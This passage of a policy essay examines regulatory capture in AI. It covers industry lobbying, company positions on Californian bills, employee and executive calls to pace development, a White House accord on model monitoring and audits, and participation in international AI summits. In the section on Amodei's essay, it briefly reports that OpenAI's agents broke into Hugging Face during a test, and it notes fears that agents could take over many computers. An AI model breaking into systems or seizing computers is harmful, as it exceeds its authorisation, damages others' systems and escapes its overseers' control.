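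Regulatory capture is still likely in AI. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the risk grows where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. As in Haas's theory, uncertain officials turn to experts, but many AI experts work for companies with money at stake.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Four were with people at European or British organisations, though the study concerned American policy. The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and academic capture in 10. In academic capture, company money or computing power shapes what researchers study, and so what policymakers hear from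 them.

These figures measure what a small group of experts believed in early 2024, not how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the study left out the people who knew most about companies' intentions and had most reason to dispute the findings.

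The interviews are more useful for their examples. One expert described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which harms matter most. Another thought attention to AI-generated text and images let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. A British expert said such arguments turn a political question in which many groups have a stake into one for technicians.

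An executive at an American think tank worried that Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House voluntary commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Legislators later made such policies compulsory, so the prediction was accurate. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can be beneficial, and a legislature might reasonably start from an existing practice.

Advocacy is better documented. Wei and colleagues cite other researchers' count that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with the industry, although that figure doesn't show what anyone conceded in them.

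Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also disagreed about what the public interest required, and together they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation or economic competitiveness, and others wanted fairness or more power for communities. An expert who cares most about fairness might see a weak law as capture, while one who cares most about innovation might see it as sensible restraint.

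### What the news reports record

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of the final talks on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

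The researchers' choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no overlap for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any instances they could not agree on.

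The study also uses a broad idea of capture. Ignoring laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, and interpreting them in contentious ways, are among the most common mechanisms it counts. Breaking a privacy law does not change the law, and under Wei and colleagues' definition it counts as capture only if the company's influence leads the regulator to let it off. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that it cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their count is best read as a list of tactics that journalists have reported.

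The most common argument accompanying these tactics, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came third.

### Burdening rivals or resisting rules?

There are two popular accounts of developers' motives. In the first, they stress catastrophe because it makes their products seem important and helps them win rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, explains how such rules could come about with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, sincere safety campaigners would persuade lawmakers that the technology is dangerous, and established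 companies would then bend the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs.

California reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A law designed to protect the largest developers would probably not exempt smaller ones from those duties, because compliance can take a much larger share of their revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion and hardly affect it, but it would take 20% from one with $100 million and might ruin it. California's exemption would spare the smaller company most of that cost.

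The second, simpler account is that developers, like most companies, want as few binding rules as possible. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the price already keeps most competitors out. Ball adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, although large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

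The arguments in the articles Birhane and colleagues studied also fit the second account better. A company trying to avoid regulation would tell officials that it stifles innovation, but one that wanted expensive rules for its rivals would gain nothing from that argument. None of the 11 recurring types of argument that Birhane and colleagues identified is a warning of catastrophe, even though a third of the Reuters sample came from the months around the Bletchley summit.

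This evidence is limited because the researchers were looking for arguments that companies and officials use to justify capture, and might not have counted a warning about biological weapons as one. Their list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them. The articles also cover technology companies in general, many of which had never warned of catastrophe.

The two accounts could be combined if developers helped decide which dangers a law covers while lobbyists weakened what it requires. The extinction statement placed no obligations on the executives who signed it, and the White House commitments of July 2023 exempted every existing model from their main promises, so a company could gain status from both and still fight a binding law. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. This combined account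 matches what happened to SB 53, but the match is only suggestive, and showing that anyone planned it would require internal company documents.

The first account gained some support in August 2026, when the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A small company can't easily object to or prepare for a rule it hasn't seen. Large companies may benefit from the secrecy without having asked for it, and according to Nolan's headline, the government is the one keeping the rules private.

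### Positions on particular laws

Companies' positions on bills are better evidence of their aims than their general statements about risk. In the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, companies tried to narrow the law. According to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, they pressed for a wide exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing threshold, which would have changed the definition of advanced models to include fewer of them. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped the French developer Mistral, in which he had a stake, by lobbying for a provision that would have exempted it.

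American developers split over SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill. A year later Anthropic supported the milder SB 53.

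OpenAI published its preferred alternative, a proposal for a federal framework, on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that this was a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government is well placed to lead because it has classified intelligence and expertise in cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These dangers are central to the early definition, so OpenAI was using that definition to argue about which level of government should regulate frontier AI.

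OpenAI also proposed basing a federal framework on voluntary commitments that developers had already adopted. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. The proposal is consistent with that motive, but also with OpenAI simply believing that its practices worked.

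Some political funding in the United States is more direct evidence for the second account. Birhane and colleagues point to a super PAC (a campaign fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

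The staff who signed the open letter wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development later, and took no position on whether to slow it now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), overstated this in its opening, which said they had urged the government to slow development. Mowshowitz thought the letter's limited request and its use of "pacing" instead of "pause" explained why so many people signed. The extinction statement of 2023 had attracted company leaders in much the same way.

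Signatories also disagreed with one another in their published comments, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new controls would not become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

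Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), helped organise the letter. Encode AI had also sponsored SB 53. The letter was therefore not purely the companies' work, although it addressed loss of control, one of the central dangers in the early definition.

### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter. Two months later he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must improve AI more slowly, though without halting training. His two reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

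His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify it.

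Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman agreed that development needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from release. Holding back releases is a much weaker commitment than slowing research, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, not in a released product.

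Amodei expected suspicion, and noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The timing of his essay encouraged such accusations, because Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described reactions ranging from dismissing the essay as marketing for the listing to calling the plan far too weak. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so the charge that his plan favours American companies has some basis.

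Either sincere concern or self-interest could explain the second step. A company that fears its own technology but can't risk falling behind needs a limit on everyone, and so does a company that wants to keep its lead. The first step is better evidence of sincerity because Anthropic accepted it before its competitors had to. But it may not have constrained Anthropic much, since the evaluators can report problems but Amodei did not say they could stop the company from training a model.

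President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Romero. The heads of several leading developers publicly supported the proposal but could not get the government to adopt it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed for the companies they lead, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments in 2023, were not among the six.

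Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the main clauses. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
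4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer repeats much of the early definition, three years later and under a different president. It does not mention harms such as discrimination or lost jobs, although the words "areas like" allow a company to monitor for them.

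The accord leaves much for companies to decide. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The main clauses don't say what makes an auditor independent. The auditor has to establish whether the controls are working "as intended", so a company that intends its controls to do little could pass easily. The clauses also set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. "Super Intelligence", the subject of the accord, had no official definition either, and on the same day Trump ordered officials to propose one within 60 days.

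Amodei's evaluators would have had more power than these auditors. He wanted them inside the company permanently, to report incidents as well as check controls. Under the accord, an auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the main clauses don't require anyone to publish them or send them to the government.

The accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In a post, Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in the technology (reproduced in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and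 Industry Leaders*).

Companies and government negotiated this text together, which easily meets the first half of the test for capture. Whether it meets the second half depends on what follows. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord will have been a useful beginning if Congress does so and adds an independent regulator, but if companies cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, they will have replaced a possible law with unenforceable promises.

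### Employees, executives and companies

People in the same company often did quite different things in 2026, so claims about what "the developers" wanted can be too simple.

| Company | Senior staff who signed the July letter | The company's response to the letter | Who signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei; co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark | Welcomed "broad agreement" | Amodei |
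| OpenAI | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; chief research officer Mark Chen | Agreed that pacing might be needed | Brockman |
| Google | Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon | Did not reply immediately to CNN | Pichai |
| Meta | Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao | Declined to comment | Zuckerberg |

OpenAI's leaders took the widest range of positions. Its chief scientist asked for ways to slow the industry down, its chief executive promised to admit outside evaluators, and its president signed the accord after backing a fund that campaigns for industry-friendly policies. At Meta, a senior scientist signed the letter, and the company would not discuss it. Comments on the letter were personal and don't represent company policy. A company's lobbying also doesn't show that its researchers are insincere about the dangers they describe.

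Researchers may believe in a danger and persuade executives to warn about it, while the company's lobbyists, who have a different job, try to keep the resulting laws weak. Both accounts of developers' motives depend on a company having a single plan, and neither is needed to explain why it would warn of a danger and also lobby for weak laws.

Amodei's next proposal may help to distinguish the motives of at least one executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he called for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit both the use of AI to improve itself and the general pace of progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei regards these measures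 as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

The details of the speed limit will help show whether an executive who supports it mainly wants to protect his company's position. If Congress capped how capable the most advanced models could be for a time, slower companies could catch up and Anthropic would lose some of its lead. If it capped how fast each company could improve, the leaders would stay ahead. An executive at a leading company who mainly wanted to protect its position would have good reason to prefer the second design, and one who supported the first would be giving up some of the company's lead.

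## Who was given a seat, and who was not?

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had also negotiated its wording with the government. Few participants in the international AI summits have had that much influence. British officials announced the topics for the 2023 Bletchley summit weeks in advance, and the main declaration came out on the first day, when ministers had barely begun their discussions.

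Guest lists do not show such differences, so it helps to separate four degrees of inclusion:

- writing the agenda, or choosing which problems a meeting will discuss
- negotiating the text, or being able to change or block its wording
- commenting, or offering views that the drafters are free to ignore
- being told the result

Suppose a nurses' union is worried about software that sets hospital shifts. If it helps write the agenda, it can ask for a session on the subject. If it can only negotiate the text, it has to fit a sentence about shifts into a declaration on something else, and will probably have to give something up in return. If it can only comment, it can write to an official but has no further say. If it has none of these roles, it learns what the declaration says from the news.

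A signature says little about which of these applied, because a government can sign a text that it had no part in drafting.

### Four summits

Hosts have had the most power over the summits. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo with 30 authors, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) explain that the host has typically chosen the guests and set the agenda, and that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain could have hosted a quite different meeting. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. The summit Britain held five years later was about frontier AI.

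The Bletchley figures in the table below count the names on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, which leaves out the host.

| Summit | Host | Stated theme | Who took part | Who signed the main text | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | Safety at the frontier of AI | 27 governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 7 multilateral organisations | 28 countries and the EU | None by a leading AI power |
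| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Largely the same governments; 16 companies signed separate commitments | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | AI for people and the planet | More than 90 countries expected, with companies and civil society groups | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China | United States, Britain |
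| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | People, planet and progress | Government leaders and the heads of several developers | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None by a leading AI power |

Even for Bletchley, the government's list of attendees does not fully match the signatories of the Declaration. New Zealand was on the list but did not sign, while Chile signed but was not on the list.

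The Seoul summit kept Bletchley's two levels, with ministers from the wider group meeting on one day and a smaller group of leaders meeting virtually. Its best-known result was a promise by 16 companies to publish frontier safety frameworks. Velasco and colleagues call it the first genuinely global agreement among advanced AI companies, since it included firms from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. China's government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments. Each company could at least refuse to sign, but people outside the companies had no such power over the promises.

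### What China was admitted to

China's invitation caused the loudest political argument over the Bletchley guest list. British politicians were already quarrelling over alleged spying in Parliament when James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023. Cleverly said that Britain could not keep the public safe from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world" (HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*).

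Liz Truss, a former prime minister, also wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider inviting China. Sunak maintained that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes the exchange and adds that China's attendance was still uncertain two days before the summit. The United States had just tightened its export controls on AI chips. The day after it did so, President Xi Jinping presented his own Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed such measures and showed that China could set its own agenda whatever role Britain gave it.

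European governments had a quieter grievance. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that Britain invited China but only six of the European Union's 27 members, though the European Commission represented the EU as a whole.

China's invitation did not cover every session. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said some were only for "like-minded" countries, according to Dao Insights. On the second day, Sunak used the same phrase for the governments that had reached an agreement with companies on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the parties as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Neither China nor the two Chinese companies invited, Alibaba and Tencent, appears in the list.

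China signed the Declaration, and it could help with the new scientific report on AI because every country at the summit had promised to nominate experts (UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). On testing, it was only told the result. Its signature does not show whether it had changed any of the wording.

There was a reasonable case for keeping China out of the testing talks, because people who test an unreleased model for weapons knowledge may learn things their governments would rather not share with a rival. But that can't explain why 17 other countries that signed the Declaration do not appear in the testing statement. They include Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland, as well as Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, which were at least represented by the EU.

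The testing statement also names ten AI companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. One of them, Inflection AI, was an American start-up founded only the year before, yet it had a place on the summit's most practical subject and the government of India did not. That arrangement is easy to defend if the aim is to test models, because Inflection had one, but harder to defend if the aim is to decide what everyone should be protected from.

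### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, unions and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. They called Bletchley "a closed door event" that paid too much attention to remote risks, and objected that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces their main arguments. Adam Cantwell-Corn worked for Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

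The organisers reported more than 100 signatories, but described them in one place as organisations, experts and campaigners, and in another as civil society organisations. The number of organisations alone may therefore have been lower. Some were very large. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reports that one signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represented 191 million members in 167 countries and territories. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International also signed.

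The letter's signatories objected to how AI was being used. They wrote about being "fired from your job by algorithm", denied a loan because of your postcode, or watched by biometric cameras. They wanted the people most exposed to these harms to have an "equal seat at the table", which in practice would mean helping to write the agenda or negotiate the text.

The signatories described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", rather than entirely absent. This was the more accurate criticism, because two of them, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were connected with organisations on the guest list.

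### The government's answer

The government had answered the main complaint four days before the letter appeared. Baroness O'Grady, a Labour peer, asked how it would make sure workers' concerns were heard at the summit, and whether it planned to invite someone from the TUC. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, replied that the summit would focus on frontier risks, not the labour market or workers' rights. He said the government took those subjects extremely seriously and looked forward to talking to union representatives afterwards (Parallel Parliament (2023)). He did not say whether the TUC would be invited, and it was not on the published guest list.

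Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, said that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The eventual list had 120 governments and organisations. The limited space does not explain why officials chose those guests over others.

The UK government offered consultation to those without a place at the summit. On 31 October, the day after the letter, it published an updated summary of these talks. It had arranged 24 events, some with partners such as the Royal Society and the technology trade body techUK. Ministers attended most of the events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part.

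The government asked for views only after it had published its five objectives for the summit, so participants were commenting on objectives already set. Its summary of their views carried a disclaimer that these were not government policy and that nobody had tried to find out whether the participants agreed with one another. Participants raised deepfakes, job losses, bias and autonomous weapons, and warned that complex rules could favour large technology companies, but misuse and loss of control remained the summit's main risks.

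The participants' comments may still have had some effect. They wanted a clearer, evidence-based picture of AI's risks, and the summit commissioned a scientific report. But Sunak had proposed that report before the summary of their comments came out, so he and the participants may have had the same idea independently. The government also promised that its new AI Safety Institute would look at social harms such as bias and disinformation, including those raised at the events. The participants could later hold the government to that promise.

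Commenting also takes staff and money, and campaigners have less of both than companies do. Marsh noted that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main philanthropic funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. The two figures cover different things and don't measure influence, but a group with two employees cannot attend 24 events as easily as Microsoft can.

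### Who got in without a model

Many of Bletchley's guests had no frontier models. The list included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center, all of which were concerned with severe risks. Officials evidently did not require guests to agree with them, since the list also included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which had spent years on present harms or had criticised the summit's focus. More than half of the 46 academic and civil society bodies were universities, academies or research institutes.

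The list included no trade unions or consumer bodies, which speak for large numbers of workers and consumers. Companies, by contrast, had their own seats and were also represented collectively by techUK and the Frontier Model Forum. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

A member of Parliament later asked the UK government to publish the lists of invitees and attendees. It replied that civil society had been represented by groups "with an important stake in the safe development of frontier AI". That criterion covers a researcher who studies chatbots but may exclude a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on one, because her interest lies in how a company uses the system. This supports the idea that a definition of risk decides whose expertise counts. It also suggests that the definition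 favoured people who study AI over people who live with its results more than it favoured one school of researchers over another.

But attending the summit mattered less than helping to choose its topics. The heads of three developers had discussed a summit with Sunak in May, and the September scope note used wording from the companies' Forum. The Algorithmic Justice League attended after others had chosen the topics, and no comparable record connects it with that choice.

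### Two refusals in Paris

France invited a wider range of people to its summit and covered more topics. The summit had separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, and open working groups met beforehand. Velasco and colleagues see this as a useful way to include people outside government. Groups that Britain had only asked to comment could now help prepare discussions on their own subjects.

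The final declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries and international bodies signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US government gave less of a formal explanation. Vice President J. D. Vance had warned in his speech at the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry, so the United States probably objected to the whole direction of the text.

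Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought it did too little about security, while the United States was wary of international rules in general. Revising the text to satisfy one might have made the other even less willing to sign.

Refusing to sign also gives a country power, but how much depends on the country. Hardly anyone outside New Zealand noticed that it hadn't signed the Bletchley Declaration, while the United States' refusal to sign the Paris statement became one of the main stories of that summit. Drafters who want a text to look successful therefore have good reason to consult the United States early, and less reason to worry about whether New Zealand or Rwanda will sign.

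Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that dozens of governments and companies committed to open, sustainable AI in the public interest, but that experts thought competing aims might prevent it.

### Did New Delhi's guests have power over the text?

India was the first country from the Global South to host a summit in the series. Hosting clearly increased India's own influence, because the host writes the agenda. India chose "impact" as the theme and gave more prominence to development and access to AI than Britain had. It already had a year's experience of the process from co-hosting the Paris summit.

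The evidence is thinner for the other newcomers. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley. The United States and Britain both signed this time, so the text probably contained little that either strongly opposed. Because the declaration relied on voluntary measures, a small country could probably have added a reference to local languages or cheaper computing, which would have required nothing of the large powers. It would have had much more trouble adding a duty on American developers to publish their models' errors in those languages.

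Successive drafts would show what the number of signatures can't, which is whether the newcomers negotiated the text or in effect only commented on it. They negotiated in a real sense if a clause from Kenya or Indonesia survived an objection from a larger country, but not if their suggestions survived only where nobody objected.

Inclusive language can also hide who is making the choices. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a summit presented as a model of "democratic AI" even though industry set much of the tone. It concludes that "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality". It also raises the concern that companies influence what shared terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. A government may therefore help negotiate every sentence of a text whose key terms others have already defined.

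### The 118 countries outside

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Those countries, mostly in the Global South, make up about three in five of the UN's 193 members. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States belonged to all seven initiatives.

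The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. The advisory body left out the UN's own work, so a country among the 118 might still have adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, as all UNESCO members did in 2021.

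The count also treats every country alike, although their populations differ enormously. British ministers told Parliament that the governments behind the Bletchley Declaration represented most of the world's people and economy. The count and the ministers' claim can both be true, because China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil all signed. The 118 countries together must therefore contain less than half of the world's people.

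The count understates the problem in one respect, because it records whether a country belonged to an initiative, not how much it could do there. Kenya's signature at Bletchley was enough to keep it out of the 118, even though Kenya had no part in the testing agreement reached the next day. The count is also out of date. Only 75 UN members belonged to any of the seven initiatives in 2024, so if more than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at least a few of the 118 must be among them.

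The UN's remedy was to set up a forum that every member can attend, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other interested groups can exchange views there, and the co-chairs then summarise the discussion. This gives a voice to countries that the summits had only informed of their decisions. But the summary does not bind anyone, so participants have less to gain from speaking there than from joining talks on an agreement that companies intend to carry out.

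### Legitimacy or speed

The difficulty behind all these arrangements is that a meeting that includes everyone may take too long to decide anything, while one that decides quickly may lack the authority to speak for those it left out. Velasco and colleagues define legitimacy as the broadly recognised fairness, representativeness and authority of a forum. They compare four ways of choosing participants:

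| Option | Who attends | Expected advantage | Expected drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-driven selection | Whoever the host invites | Quick decisions and a tailored agenda | Changing membership and suspicions of favouritism |
| Curated membership | Countries that meet agreed criteria | Continuity and perhaps stronger commitments | A few powerful countries may dominate |
| Blended model | A permanent core and the host's guests | Continuity with a wider range of views | Tension between members and guests |
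| Universal participation | Any country | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions and weak texts |

They recommend combining the curated and blended models in two tracks, one on the governance of advanced AI and the other on AI in the public interest. They suggest 16 possible members for the first track: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading developers would join them, possibly as observers.

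The plan has the advantage of putting China in the main negotiations permanently, which Britain did not do at Bletchley, and it would also include India and the United Arab Emirates. Published criteria, reviewed from time to time, would be fairer than a list a host draws up in private, and a country outside the core would know what it had to do to join.

It would also set some countries back. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration, but none is on the suggested list. The first track would have no African or Latin American members. Its members would write its agenda, choose the summit hosts from among themselves, and form the committee that runs the series. Velasco and colleagues also advise concentrating political declarations on that track. Kenya could discuss public services in the second track, but it would have less influence on frontier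 AI than it had in 2023.

The suggested criteria for a seat include a country's AI capabilities, its authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulatory framework. These measure what a country can contribute to controlling the technology, not how badly a failure would hurt its people. An island state whose banks and hospitals depend on foreign models could be among the countries most exposed to a failure and still have no claim to a seat.

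Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in broader institutions, so the summits need not duplicate them. They also want the summits to consider the Global South's needs and work regularly with the UN. Their argument is partly convincing, since an agreement on testing frontier models depends mostly on the few governments that can reach the developers. It would be stronger if the broader institutions had any say over what the core group decides.

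Several of the memo's authors, including Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and Yoshua Bengio, had helped establish the early definition. Others worked at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, and the memo states that not every author agrees with every recommendation. Some of the people who had helped define the subject were therefore also proposing who should be allowed to govern it, though this overlap does not make the proposal wrong.

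In their memo, which appeared before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues expected large gatherings to struggle to agree because they include so many interests. But the dozens of newcomers in Paris did not block the declaration. The two governments that refused to sign had both belonged to the inner group at Bletchley, and both are on the list for the first track. A smaller meeting that included them would still have had to settle their disagreement.

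Britain's complaint that the Paris text was too vague supports the case for a small group, because a text that 60 signatories have to accept is likely to be vague. But the United States refused to sign for other reasons, so excluding Rwanda or Chile from the negotiations would not have changed its decision.

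## Would a wider group have defined the risks differently?

Critics of the AI safety community think a wider group would have listed different dangers. Bristow and colleagues summarise the critics' charge that a community made up largely of highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds claims to speak for humanity and overlooks dangers its own members are unlikely to face. Bristow and colleagues themselves say only that differences in background may partly explain why the two camps value different things.

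The ideal test would give two groups with different members the same question and evidence. The nearest substitute is to compare the lists of risks that larger groups have published since 2023. Those groups had different instructions as well as different members, so a difference between two lists may not be due to who wrote them.

### Who drew up the later lists

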